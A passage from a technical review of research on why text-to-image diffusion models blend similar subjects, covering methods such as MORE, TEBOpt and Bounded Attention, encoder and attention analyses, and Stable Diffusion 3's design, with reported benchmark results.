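Generation takes 50 steps. In the first 10, the unmodified model works from a plain prompt such as "a cat wearing a tie and a dog with sunglasses", while the software weakens the attention between the tie and the dog's region. It then decodes the rough picture, and a multimodal language model finds the two animals so that a segmentation program can produce masks. In the remaining 40 steps, the network makes a separate prediction for each subject, using only that subject's weights and a prompt that mentions nobody else:

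$$\hat{\epsilon} = \sum_i M_i \odot \epsilon_{W+D_i}(z_t, \text{prompt}_i) + \Big(1 - \sum_i M_i\Big) \odot \epsilon_{\text{background}}$$

Anna's patches would then go through W + D_A, so the error term D_B x would not arise in her region. This requires an extra pass through the network for each subject at every step. As with regional prompting, self-attention can still carry over features from the neighbouring figure.

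Zhang, Zhao and Gao tested MultiCompose on 10 plush toys, 9 cats and 11 dogs, combined with 21 accessories such as scarves and hats. They generated 10,080 pictures and scored a random 5,000 by combining image-similarity measures with a multimodal language model's judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1, MultiCompose scored 0.77 for likeness and 0.63 for putting the accessories on the right subject, compared with 0.72 and 0.50 for the best rival, MIP-Adapter. An error score that counts leaked, altered and missing accessories fell from 0.55 to 0.39, so many mistakes remained.

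Giving every subject the same full prompt in the last 40 steps, while keeping the masks and separate weights, lowered likeness from 0.77 to 0.65. Separate weights are therefore not enough if both names stay in the prompt. Skipping the layout phase made the output collapse to one subject. The same researchers designed the benchmark, and its prompts listed every accessory, whereas prompts usually don't mention a hero's emblem.

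Xia's method, MORE, works on FLUX.1-dev. It keeps a whole collection of LoRAs loaded in merged form, so a user can name any two subjects without reloading. The merging step looks for one change D that reproduces each LoRA's output on that LoRA's own inputs:

$$\min_D \sum_k \|D X_k - D_k X_k\|^2$$

This objective is the same as Mix-of-Show's with M written as W + D, because the Wx terms cancel. MORE restricts D to combinations of the existing LoRAs, so the solution can be calculated directly, and then compresses the solution into one small LoRA. The result still splits into one part per subject, plus a small shared part.

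During the first 30% of the steps, MORE switches off Ben's part in Anna's region and Anna's part in Ben's. It also adds a bonus to the attention scores between each region and its own subject's words. The bonus starts at 2, which multiplies the odds that a patch attends to the right words by at least 7.4 (e²), and then shrinks to almost nothing. A penalty half as large reduces attention between the two regions.

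At five of the early steps, the network makes a second prediction with the regions swapped. MORE then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, much as ordinary guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt. If both regions contain the same hybrid, swapping them changes little, so the guidance favours pictures in which the regions differ.

Xia chose the settings on one group of random seeds and then tested them on held-out seeds. The test used 20 prompts and six seeds, giving 120 pictures per method for each collection size. The prompts were the same ones used to choose the settings, so the test shows that MORE works with new noise, but it doesn't show whether MORE works with new scenes. A picture passed if a detector found both kinds of object in separate places and the picture wasn't a split-screen collage.

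| Method | Both present, 10 LoRAs in the collection | Both present, 20 LoRAs |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev without LoRAs | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| The two requested LoRAs, added | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| FreeFuse | 50.8% | 35.8% |
| MORE, layout found automatically | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| MORE, layout supplied | 94.2% | 78.3% |

FreeFuse, the strongest competing method, finds a region for each subject and applies that subject's LoRA only there. Like the simple sum, it had only the two requested LoRAs loaded, which should make its task easier than MORE's. Even unmodified FLUX did badly, perhaps partly because its prompts also contained the meaningless word "sks".

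Neither half of MORE was enough on its own. With ten LoRAs, the merged weights without routing to regions kept both subjects in 22.5% of pictures, and routing applied to the two original LoRAs kept them in 59.2%. Adding the attention bonus to FLUX without any LoRAs raised the rate from 26.7% to 78.3%. Much of the gain in the table therefore comes from preventing neglect, where a subject is missing from the picture.

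The evidence on blending is weaker. Average similarity to the reference photographs was 0.339 for MORE and 0.302 for FreeFuse, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. The two subjects in MORE's pictures also resembled each other more than those in FreeFuse's (0.72 against 0.55), though missing subjects distort that comparison. MORE did worse when one subject had a large region and the other a small one, with both appearing in 47.5% of pictures. In the user study, MORE did not lose any of 50 blind comparisons, but the only rater was the author.

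All the subjects were pets, toys and objects, and most prompts paired different kinds of thing, such as a cat and a robot toy. Two comic heroes trained in the same way would both be "sks man", so the prompt would be "a sks man and a sks man", with no way to tell Anna's brother from Ben. They would need at least separate trigger words, which Xia didn't test.

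## 2024: finding where in the network two subjects mix

A fix that reduces blending doesn't necessarily show where the blending came from. In 2024 two research groups looked for the source directly and gave different answers. Chen and colleagues, who had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw pairs of animals, attributed it to the text encoder. Dahary and colleagues attributed it to the attention layers of the denoising network. Cleaning the encoder's vectors for "Batman" and "Superman" before generation starts should keep the two men apart if the encoder is the cause, but they can still blend if the denoising network is.

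### One-way mixing in the text encoder

In CLIP's text encoder, tokens take in information only from earlier tokens because of a causal mask, a grid of numbers M that the encoder adds to the scores in the usual attention formula:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

The score in row i and column j determines how much token i takes in from token j. Adding −∞ to a score makes its weight zero.

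The prompt's content also spreads into vectors that don't belong to any word. The encoder always produces 77 vectors and fills the unused positions with padding. Language models usually have a second mask that keeps the padding empty. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that CLIP's encoder lacks this mask, so the padding vectors take in the whole prompt. "A cat and a dog" takes up seven positions, including the start and end markers, which leaves 70 padding vectors that image patches can attend to.

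When a prompt named two animals, the first appeared alone 2.3 times as often as the second. Chen and colleagues attribute this bias to one-way mixing. The same pattern appeared with three animals. In one of the six possible orders, the first animal appeared alone in 24.7% of pictures, the second in 14.4% and the third in 4.8%. Stable Diffusion almost never drew all three without mixing them, whatever the order.

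To find out which vectors matter, Chen and colleagues hid some of them from the denoising network by adding −10,000 to their cross-attention scores, which has practically the same effect as adding −∞. They did this for all 400 prompts. The table uses "a cat and a dog" as the example, and the pictures not counted in each row showed neither animal.

| Hidden words | Both animals, unmixed | Mixture | Only the first animal | Only the second |
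|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.25% | 20.25% | 46.00% | 20.00% |
| "a cat and a dog" | 3.00% | 17.75% | 33.25% | 42.00% |
| "a cat and" | 2.75% | 9.00% | 3.00% | 82.00% |
| "and a dog" | 0.50% | 4.25% | 89.00% | 1.75% |

With all five words hidden, 96% of the pictures still showed at least one of the animals or a mixture, so the markers and padding carry enough information to draw them. But the bias towards the first animal disappeared and even reversed slightly. That fits the explanation, because the bias should come mainly from the second animal's vector, which was now hidden.

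The table also gives a rough estimate of how much blending this contamination causes. Hiding "a cat and" leaves the network with the vector for "dog", which may contain some cat, and 9% of the pictures were mixtures. Hiding "and a dog" leaves the vector for "cat", which can't contain any dog, and 4.25% were mixtures. The markers and padding were the same in both cases. The difference of 19 pictures out of 400 is more than chance would usually produce, but it is small compared with ordinary use, where 20.25% of pictures were mixtures.

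### What clean vectors change

The more direct test replaced the second animal's vector with a clean one. Mixtures fell from 81 pictures to 69, which could be due to chance. The effect on the order bias was clearer, as the first animal now appeared alone 1.45 times as often as the second, down from 2.3. One-way mixing therefore explains the order bias much better than it explains the blending.

Chen and colleagues also removed all the carry-over between tokens. The order bias nearly vanished, and mixtures fell to 12%, but none of the 400 pictures showed both animals unmixed. This was because the two animals competed for the same place. In the cross-attention maps, each animal's token acted on the centre of the picture.

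These results look worse for the encoder explanation if one counts only the pictures that contained features of both animals. Normally, 62% of those pictures were mixtures, compared with 71% after one vector was replaced and 100% without any carry-over. Reducing the carry-over also made it rarer for both animals to appear. A "dog" vector that contains a little "cat" may help the network place the dog to one side, since captions that mention a cat and then a dog usually go with pictures of two animals. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that some carry-over does more good than harm.

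The 12% of mixtures that remained can't have come from mixing between the tokens, because there was none left. The denoising network must have produced them from separate vectors. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that the denoising process still affects whether objects mix or disappear.

They also tested 1,000 prompts that combined people, animals and objects, such as "a woman and a chair". CLIP's causal mask works the same way on these prompts, but only about 0.3% of the pictures were mixtures. The true rate may be higher, because the software counted a mixture only when an object detector found both things in almost the same place, so it could miss a woman wearing a dress made of a chair's upholstery. Still, the gap between 0.3% and 20% is so large that the subjects' similarity must matter a great deal.

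Some of that similarity may be in the text vectors even without any carry-over. Chen and colleagues encoded animal names one at a time and found that animals with similar colours or sizes, such as a penguin and a panda, tend to have similar vectors. Similar vectors act on overlapping parts of the picture. The vectors for Batman and Superman are probably similar too, and removing the traces of "Batman" from the "Superman" vector wouldn't change that.

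### TEBOpt, a repair to the text vectors

Because complete cleaning did harm, Chen and colleagues developed a gentler method called TEBOpt, short for Text Embedding Balance Optimization. It adjusts the text vectors before generation to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\min_i \, \text{sim}(e_i, p_i) \;+\; \underset{i,\; j \ne i}{\text{average}} \; \text{sim}(e_i, e_j)$$

Here e_i is the vector of animal i in the full prompt, p_i is its clean vector from a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", and sim is cosine similarity. The index j runs over the other words in the prompt. The first term rewards vectors that stay close to their clean versions, and only the worst match counts because the term takes the minimum. The second term rewards vectors that differ from the rest of the prompt. The software makes up to 20 updates and stops when the loss reaches −0.7, for example with similarities of 0.95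 to the clean vector and 0.25 to the other words. The updates add about a second to the eight seconds a picture takes.

They tested TEBOpt alone and together with Attend-and-Excite and SynGen, which steer cross-attention during image generation. The test used 400 prompts with two animals each, and its baseline differs slightly from the one above.

| Method | Both animals, unmixed | Mixture | Only the first animal | Only the second |
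|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.5% | 21.5% | 45.0% | 17.0% |
| with TEBOpt | 15.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 34.0% | 26.5% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| with TEBOpt | 35.0% | 21.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| SynGen | 52.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| with TEBOpt | 56.5% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a 125.42% improvement in "information balance" for Stable Diffusion. This figure reflects only how often each animal appears alone relative to the other. That ratio fell from 2.65 to 1.39, so its distance from a perfect 1 shrank from 164.71% to 39.29%, a difference of 125.42 percentage points. The share of pictures with both animals unmixed rose by half a percentage point.

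TEBOpt cut mixtures by 3 to 5 percentage points in all three cases, about the size of the contamination effect in the masking experiment. The methods that act on the denoising network did far more to get both animals into the picture, but they didn't reduce mixtures by much. Attend-and-Excite increased them, which fits a loss that makes each subject appear but doesn't keep the subjects apart.

SynGen's published loss is zero for a prompt without modifiers, such as "a cat and a dog", so it shouldn't have changed the pictures in the SynGen rows. The runs presumably used a version of the code that also pushes unmodified nouns apart, which is how Chen and colleagues describe SynGen's effect. If so, a similar version could help with "Batman and Superman".

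TEBOpt also works with Stable Diffusion 3, a later model with additional text encoders. On 1,000 prompts about coloured objects, it raised the share of pictures with both objects unmixed from 68.4% to 76.3%.

### Other encoders, other order effects

The encoder explanation looks different for a model without a causal mask. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) mainly studied FLUX-schnell, a fast version of FLUX whose main text encoder, T5, lets every token take in information from the tokens on both sides. They encoded a whole prompt, kept only the vectors of one word or phrase, replaced the rest with padding, and generated a picture. A vision-language model then checked whether anything else from the prompt appeared in the picture. If the same thing didn't appear when they encoded the word or phrase alone, it must have entered those vectors from the rest of the prompt.

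This happened in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases. The information came about equally often from an earlier word (835 cases) and a later one (823 cases). The automatic check agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. Most of the harmful cases involved a word with two meanings. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" produced a pool table.

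On prompts that the researchers chose because they showed this fault, replacing the vector with a clean one cut FLUX.1-dev's misreadings from 79% to 20%. The same kind of replacement barely reduced the blends in Chen and colleagues' animal test. It works when the encoder has misread the word, but animal blends usually don't come from a misreading.

Word order can also matter for reasons unrelated to the encoder's mask. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that differed only in the order of the things they named. They found that in modern image generators, this order still influences where each thing goes and can swap the roles of two subjects. Their evidence suggests that the effect comes mainly from the training data and arises in the early steps, when the layout forms. People may tend to describe pictures in some regular order when they write captions,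 and a model can learn this habit with any encoder. Part of the order bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4 may have the same source.

### Similar patches in the denoising network

Dahary and colleagues looked at the image side of attention. Patches showing similar subjects have similar queries, so they receive similar mixtures of words and of other patches.

"Be Yourself: Bounded Attention for Multi-Subject Text-to-Image Generation" plotted the cross-attention queries of several animals in Stable Diffusion along the two directions in which the queries varied most. When a kitten and a puppy were generated in separate pictures, their queries overlapped a little. When both were in one picture, the queries mixed, and the puppy had a kitten's raised ears and triangular nose. The queries of a hamster and a squirrel were already mixed in separate pictures, and in a joint picture the squirrel lost its distinctive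 ears and got the hamster's pink feet. These are a few examples, with no count of how often such blending occurs, and queries that coincide in a two-dimensional plot can still differ in other directions.

The attention formula shows how this account fits together with the encoder account. Let a be a patch on Batman and b a patch on Superman, with queries q_a and q_b, and let k_B and k_S be the keys of the two names. At each patch, the ratio of the weight on "Batman" to the weight on "Superman" depends on the difference between their scores. Comparing the two patches gives

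$$\log\frac{w_B(a)}{w_S(a)} - \log\frac{w_B(b)}{w_S(b)} = \frac{(q_a - q_b)\cdot(k_B - k_S)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If the right-hand side is 4, the ratio at Batman's patch is about 55 times the ratio at Superman's (e⁴). If it is 0.4, the ratio is only 1.5 times as large, and the two men receive nearly the same mixture. The right-hand side is small if either the patches or the names are alike. Changing the text vectors directly affects the names but not the patches. This may be why TEBOpt lowered the average similarity between the two animals' vectors by 37% but increased the distance between their cross-attention maps by only 14%.

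The layers in which two subjects mix depend on how the subjects resemble each other. In Stable Diffusion's U-shaped denoising network, the first layers shrink the grid of patches and the last layers enlarge it again. The coarse layers in the middle mostly determine shape and meaning, while the fine layers at the two ends mostly determine texture and colour. The queries of the kitten and the puppy overlapped on grids of 16 by 16, 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 patches. The queries of a lizard and a fruit with a similar texture overlapped only on the finest grid, and the model mixed up their surfaces. Two caped heroes have nearly the same shape, so their queries should overlap in the coarse layers even if their costumes have different colours.

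### Measuring attention between figures

Dahary and colleagues' crab and frog show self-attention leaking between two animals, but only at a few patches. *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* reports a broader measurement. The researchers generated a picture, outlined its subjects with segmentation software, and generated the picture again from the same seed while recording the self-attention weights. They then calculated the average weight a subject's patches gave to each patch of another subject and to each background patch. With two subjects, each patch of the other subject got 13% more weight than each background patch (15% using a second background figure in the paper). With three subjects, the difference was 36%.

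With two subjects, the weight on a single patch of the other subject was only about 0.00012. But on a 64 by 64 grid, a man who fills a quarter of the picture covers 1,024 patches, and together they would supply about 12% of what each patch on the other man takes in from the picture. This happens in successive layers at every step.

The comparison with the background doesn't prove that patches in one figure give weight to patches in the other because the figures look alike. The same researchers found that a patch gives more weight to nearby patches than to distant ones. Two people standing close together are nearer to each other than to the corners of the picture, which could explain some of the gap. But the patches closest to a person's outline are usually background, which would narrow the gap. Comparing similar and dissimilar subjects at the same distance would help show whether resemblance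 matters.

Removing this attention gave the researchers better evidence that it causes blending. Their method, Isolation Attention, stops each subject's patches from taking in anything from the other subjects but still lets them take in the background. Each character also had a reference portrait, which the same generator had made from a description. Isolation raised the score on Detect-and-Compare, which penalises hybrids, from 0.559 to 0.636 for two subjects and from 0.238 to 0.364 for three.

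The full system also moves the portraits' features to match each character's position. In a user study, the researchers compared it with a version that lacked only the isolation. For pictures with two subjects, voters judged the characters more consistent in the full system 31.3% of the time, less consistent 6.7% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference. For three subjects, the shares were 40.0% and 8.6%. The characters included wizards, pirates and astronauts, who are closer to superheroes than cats and dogs are. But the system also drew features from the portraits, so the results may not hold for prompts that only name the characters.

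### Bounded Attention

Dahary and colleagues' method, Bounded Attention, blocks leakage in both cross-attention and self-attention. They argue that treating only one of them isn't enough, because each reinforces the other. The user supplies a box for each subject, and the software adds a mask to the attention scores, much like the causal mask in CLIP:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(QK^T + M\right)$$

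The mask M contains 0 where attention is allowed and −∞ where it isn't. In cross-attention, the patches in Batman's box can't attend to the token "Superman". In self-attention, they can't attend to patches in Superman's box.

Suppose a patch on Batman's glove has a score of 2.0 for his other glove, 1.6 for Superman's hand and 1.0 for a piece of the background (invented numbers, counting only these three patches). The weights are about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Masking Superman's hand changes them to 0.73, 0 and 0.27. The weights still add up to 1, but the patch now receives information only from Batman and the background.

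The subjects keep their connection to the background because blocking it lowers the quality of the picture, especially for small boxes. The background also needs information from the subjects to form their shadows and reflections. So the subjects can still mix indirectly. A patch of sky can take in information about Superman in one layer and pass it to Batman in the next.

After encoding the prompt, the software also removes the vectors for numbers and for words such as "and" and "next to", because Dahary and colleagues noticed that these carry features of the subjects around them. This agrees with the evidence that CLIP spreads content over the whole prompt. But the software doesn't change the subjects' own vectors, so in "a kitten and a puppy" the vector for "puppy" may still contain features of the kitten. Even so, the method separates the animals well in the examples, which is another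 sign that this contamination isn't the main cause of blending.

A mask alone doesn't ensure that Batman appears in his box. Early in the process, the software therefore also adjusts the latent to reduce a loss for each subject i:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = 1 - \frac{\text{attention inside box } i}{\text{attention inside box } i + \alpha \times \text{attention outside it}}$$

If the attention inside the box totals 6, the attention outside totals 2, and α is 2, the loss is 1 − 6/(6 + 2 × 2) = 0.4. α equals the number of subjects, so attention outside the box raises the loss more when the picture has more subjects. The software adds up the squares of the subjects' losses, which gives the subject with the highest loss the most influence.

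Earlier methods also steered attention into boxes, but they didn't mask the other subjects. One of them, Layout Guidance, pushed the queries of the kitten and the puppy apart and produced a puppy without a face. Dahary and colleagues argue that the two animals' queries should be similar because the animals are similar, and that forcing the queries apart damages the picture. This objection might also apply to methods such as SynGen, but Dahary and colleagues didn't test that.

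After the early steps, the software replaces the boxes with outlines of the figures, which it finds by grouping patches with similar self-attention and updates every five steps. The outlines help with fine details. Without them, a lizard next to a turtle got shell-like markings on its back. When the researchers turned off the masks after the steering, the lizard became a second turtle, and the red colour the prompt gave the lizard went to the wrong animal. Each of these comparisons rests on one or two examples.

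The main test used DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, and an object detector.

| Method | Share of requested objects found | Correct spatial arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Layout Guidance | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| BoxDiff | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| MultiDiffusion | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.91 | 0.43 |

The detector learned from photographs of real things, so it may count a kitten with a puppy's nose as an ordinary kitten. Dahary and colleagues therefore measured leakage with a user study, reported in their preprint. They used ChatGPT to choose five pairs of animals that look similar but are easy to tell apart. For each pair and layout, users saw six pictures from Bounded Attention and six from a competing method, none selected by hand. Users picked the realistic pictures that matched the prompt and layout and showed no leakage. From 330 responses by 32 users,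 the researchers estimated the probability that a chosen picture came from Bounded Attention. It was 0.85 against Layout Guidance, 0.72 against BoxDiff and 0.95 against MultiDiffusion.

Users chose about two and a half pictures from Bounded Attention for every one from BoxDiff. The study doesn't report what share of all the pictures users chose, so it doesn't show how often the method fails. Dahary and colleagues say that some leakage remains, and that success depends on whether the random seed suits the layout. In one example with five similar string instruments on a wall, two guitars came out as paintings.

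Subjects can still touch when masks separate them. In one example, Bounded Attention drew a penguin riding a white bear. But if Batman and Superman were shaking hands, the mask would keep information about Superman's fingers from reaching Batman's. The model would have to coordinate the two hands through the shared background and during the steps before the outlines settle. None of the tests used named characters.

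These findings come from models with separate cross-attention and self-attention layers, but the newer joint-attention models have a similar problem. *AnchorDiff* (2026) uses attention to locate each object from the prompt in a picture. When two objects look alike, the attention for one word also covers part of the other object. Attention between image patches helps to tell the objects apart, because patches of the same object have similar patterns of attention. The attention that passes features between figures therefore also contains information about where one figure ends and the other begins, and Bounded Attention uses this information to draw its outlines.

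### Making hybrids on purpose

Some researchers want a hybrid, and their experiments show which conditions are enough to produce one. Longari, Olearo and colleagues (2024), in *How to Blend Concepts in Diffusion Models*, and Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared four ways to merge two things, such as a lion and a cat, in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

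- Averaging: the software encodes the two names separately and gives the network the average of their vectors.
- Switching: the network receives "lion" for the early steps and "cat" for the rest.
- Alternating: the network receives "lion" and "cat" on alternate steps.
- Splitting: at every step, the layers up to the middle of the network receive "lion", and the layers after it receive "cat".

All four can produce hybrids. In switching, alternating and splitting, the text encoder never processes the two names together, so neither vector contains anything from the other, and no patch has to divide its cross-attention between the names within a layer. The denoising network can therefore build a hybrid without carry-over between the names, as it did in 12% of Chen and colleagues' pictures that had none. Unlike prompts that cause accidental blending, these prompts never ask for two figures in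 one picture.

Averaging two subjects' text vectors is also enough to blend them, at least for some pairs. In the larger study, 100 people ranked the four results for each pair from 1 (best blend) to 4 (worst).

| Method | Average rank, similar pairs (such as lion and cat) | Average rank, dissimilar pairs (such as turtle and broccoli) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.24 | 2.76 |
| Switching | 2.23 | 2.27 |
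| Alternating | 2.54 | 2.35 |
| Splitting | 2.99 | 2.62 |

Averaging did about as well as the best method for similar pairs but was the worst for dissimilar ones. In the smaller study, of 23 people, it was clearly best for pairs of animals. Its average rank there was 1.98, against 2.39 for switching. The researchers chose the best picture from ten seeds for each method, so the ranks don't show how often a hybrid appears. But they fit the earlier finding that averaging the vectors of two celebrities gives a believable face.

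The proportions also matter. When Olearo and colleagues averaged 25% of one thing with 75% of another, some of the results looked almost entirely like one of the two. A small amount of "Batman" in the vector for "Superman" may therefore have no visible effect, which would help explain why cleaning the vectors changes so little.

Switching works best when the two names would produce similarly arranged pictures from the same seed. For example, the early steps fix the overall shape of a lion, and the later steps can fill in the details of a cat. With "tea" followed by "pot", the network couldn't turn one shape into the other, and the picture showed mostly tea. In other cases the picture lost its fine detail and looked like a cartoon. Splitting also tends to keep the shape of the first thing and add details from the second. Batman and Superman would probably have similar positions and outlines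 given the same seed, so either one's details could fit the other's body.

The effect of resemblance between the subjects is clearest with alternating, which pushes the latent towards one name in one step and the other name in the next, much as Composable Diffusion pushes it towards both within a single step. Alternating often gave a hybrid for a lion and a cat, but for a bull and a pit, which have no shape in common, it drew a bull standing in a pit.

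## 2024: Stable Diffusion 3 and stronger text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 changed both parts of the generator that researchers had blamed for mixing two subjects. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, added a language model to the CLIP text encoders and merged cross-attention and self-attention into one operation. They also trained the generator partly on detailed captions written by another model, as OpenAI had done for DALL-E 3 the year before. Stable Diffusion 3 drew ordinary pairs of objects much better than older versions did, but it still often failed with similar subjects, such as a duck and a goose.

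### T5 beside CLIP

Stable Diffusion 3 encodes the prompt with two CLIP encoders and the 4.7-billion-parameter T5-XXL encoder. CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures, which it could mostly do without tracking which adjective went with which noun. T5 was trained to fill in missing stretches of text. To complete "the grass was green and the sky was ___", a model has to connect the gap with "sky" rather than "grass", so this training gives more weight to which thing has which property.

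Stable Diffusion 3 puts the encoders' outputs into one list of 154 vectors, 77 from the two CLIP encoders combined and 77 from T5. The word "Superman" therefore appears twice, in a CLIP version and a T5 version. FLUX.1 takes its token vectors from T5 alone.

Esser and colleagues switched off each text encoder at random in about 46% of training examples, so the finished model works with any of them missing. This let them measure what T5 adds by comparing pictures made with and without it. People preferred the pictures made without T5 46% of the time for following the prompt, where 50% would mean no difference. T5 mattered more for drawing written words, where the pictures made without it were preferred only 38% of the time, and for very detailed prompts. The comparison didn't test binding separately, but it suggests that T5 wasn't the main reason for the improvement over earlier models.

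Other comparisons of encoders disagree about which is best:

- *DiT-Air* (2025) found that T5 consistently did worst. A CLIP encoder without the causal mask did best on most measures, and a language model did best on GenEval.
- *i1* (2026) found the best results with T5Gemma, a newer encoder of the same general type as T5, and further gains from combining it with other encoders.
- *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that language models did worse than T5 if the generator received only the vectors from their last layer.

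*Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced the T5 encoder in FLUX with smaller versions. Attribute binding got worse, while most other abilities hardly changed. A stronger encoder therefore seems to help bind attributes that the prompt states. None of these studies tested character names, where the prompt leaves the attributes out.

### One attention operation for words and patches

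In joint attention, the software stacks the text vectors X_T on top of the image patches X_I and computes queries, keys and values for both:

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} X_T W_Q^T \\ X_I W_Q^I \end{bmatrix}, \quad K = \begin{bmatrix} X_T W_K^T \\ X_I W_K^I \end{bmatrix}, \quad V = \begin{bmatrix} X_T W_V^T \\ X_I W_V^I \end{bmatrix}$$

Text and image each have their own learned matrices W, because words and patches are very different kinds of data. The usual attention formula then runs once over text and image together. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches, so with the text included, each patch divides its attention among 4,250 items. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading models now use this design.

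In Stable Diffusion 3, patches still take in information from words and from other patches, but words now also take in information from patches and from one another in every block of the network. In the older Stable Diffusion models, the encoder's vector for "Superman" stayed the same from the first step to the last. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) points out that the text vectors in this newer design change from block to block.

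This could help keep two heroes separate. Once a man begins to form on the right, the vector for "Superman" can take in information from his patches and may then match them better than the patches on the left. But if it takes in information from both men, or directly from "Batman", the next block passes the mixture on. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often with names.

The operation also keeps a weakness of the older formula. The ratio between a patch's attention weights for the two names depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding thousands of patches to the same softmax makes both weights smaller but leaves their ratio unchanged.

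Esser and colleagues trained both their design and a similar network with separate cross-attention. Their design had lower prediction error on pictures not used in training, better picture quality and a closer overall match to the caption. They didn't compare how well the two networks bind attributes.

### Captions that say what belongs to whom

The case for better captions is that the text accompanying pictures on the web often describes them poorly. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the DALL-E 3 paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues, gives the example of a photograph of a bathtub whose text begins "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Even accurate captions tend to name the main subject and leave out colours, positions and number. If a caption only says "cubes", a model can't learn from it that the left-hand cube is red.

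Betker and colleagues trained a captioner, a model that writes a description of a picture. They fine-tuned it on long descriptions that covered the background, colours and style as well as the subject, then used it to caption every picture in the training set. They also trained three generators, all with T5 as the encoder, that differed only in their training captions. The first used only the original captions, the second used 95% short machine-written captions, and the third used 95% long ones. The two generators trained on machine-written captions matched their prompts slightly better when the prompts were ordinary captions and clearly better when they were long descriptions. However, the match was scored by CLIP similarity, which is a poor measure of whether a colour is on the right object.

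DALL-E 3, trained on 95% long captions, scored 81.1% on a colour-binding test, which measures how reliably a model puts colours on the right objects. DALL-E 2 scored 59.2% and Stable Diffusion XL 61.9%. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so the gain can't be attributed to the captions alone.

Esser and colleagues isolated the effect of captions better. They trained two small versions of Stable Diffusion 3, one on the original captions and one on an even mix of original and machine-written captions, and tested both on GenEval.

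| GenEval task | Original captions | Half machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.00% | 93.75% |
| Colour of one object | 71.54% | 68.09% |
| Two objects | 41.41% | 52.53% |
| Relative position | 6.50% | 18.00% |
| Colours of two objects | 11.75% | 24.75% |

The new captions improved scores only on tasks involving several things, not on single objects. The score for colouring two objects correctly doubled, though three quarters of those pictures were still wrong. The gains are good evidence that detailed captions teach binding.

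Machine-written captions could leave out a character's name or get it wrong. Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often invented or omitted the species of a flower or bird, and that DALL-E 3 was unreliable for such specific terms. If a captioner describes a superhero as "a muscular man in a blue suit and red cape", the model is trained to attach the cape to the man but learns nothing about the name. If the caption gives the wrong name, the model learns to connect that name with the wrong character. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that the accuracy of training captions matters more than their completeness, which suggests that a wrong name does more harm than a missing one.

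Esser and colleagues kept half of the original captions so that the model wouldn't forget concepts the captioner didn't know. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes another solution, giving the captioner the original web text along with the picture so that the new caption keeps the names.

A model trained on long captions works best with similar prompts, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand short prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3. On DrawBench, this raised the share of correct pictures from 70.4% to 81.0%. An expanded version of "Batman and Superman" might mention Batman's cowl and Superman's S and put one man on the left, which would give the model details to attach to each character. Betker and colleagues didn't test this with characters, and they note that DALL-E 3 often ignored phrases such as "to the left of". They attribute this to the captioner, which was unreliable about positions.

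### Ordinary pairs

Esser and colleagues also compared finished models on GenEval.

| Model | Two objects present | Both colours right |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 6% |
| DALL-E 2 | 66% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 23% |
| DALL-E 3 | 87% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, largest version | 94% | 60% |

The largest version of Stable Diffusion 3 has 8 billion parameters and was further trained on human preferences. Without that training and at a lower resolution, the same network scored 84% and 43%, and a smaller network scored 74% and 36%. Model size and preference training therefore account for a good part of the progress, along with the encoder, attention and captions.

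Prompts that list more objects remain difficult. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later version, on GenEval prompts with more objects. The model drew every object in 82% of pictures for two objects, 59% for four and 24% for six. If each object appeared independently in about 90% of pictures, all six should appear in about 54%, so each object seems more likely to be left out when the prompt has more of them.

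### Similar subjects

In *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that Stable Diffusion 3 still got wrong, because the prompts from older studies had become too easy. They used ChatGPT to write 90 new prompts, 30 each with two, three and four similar subjects, including animals, plants, fruits, vehicles and balls. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with the 2-billion-parameter version of the model.

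Stable Diffusion 3 had a success rate of 53.1% for two similar subjects, 37.9% for three and 33.1% for four, as measured by an object detector. When GPT-4o mini, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, judged 50 of the pictures for each prompt, the rates were 68.2%, 31.2% and 22.5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had lower rates than Stable Diffusion 3 with the detector, at 52.0%, 34.0% and 26.2%.

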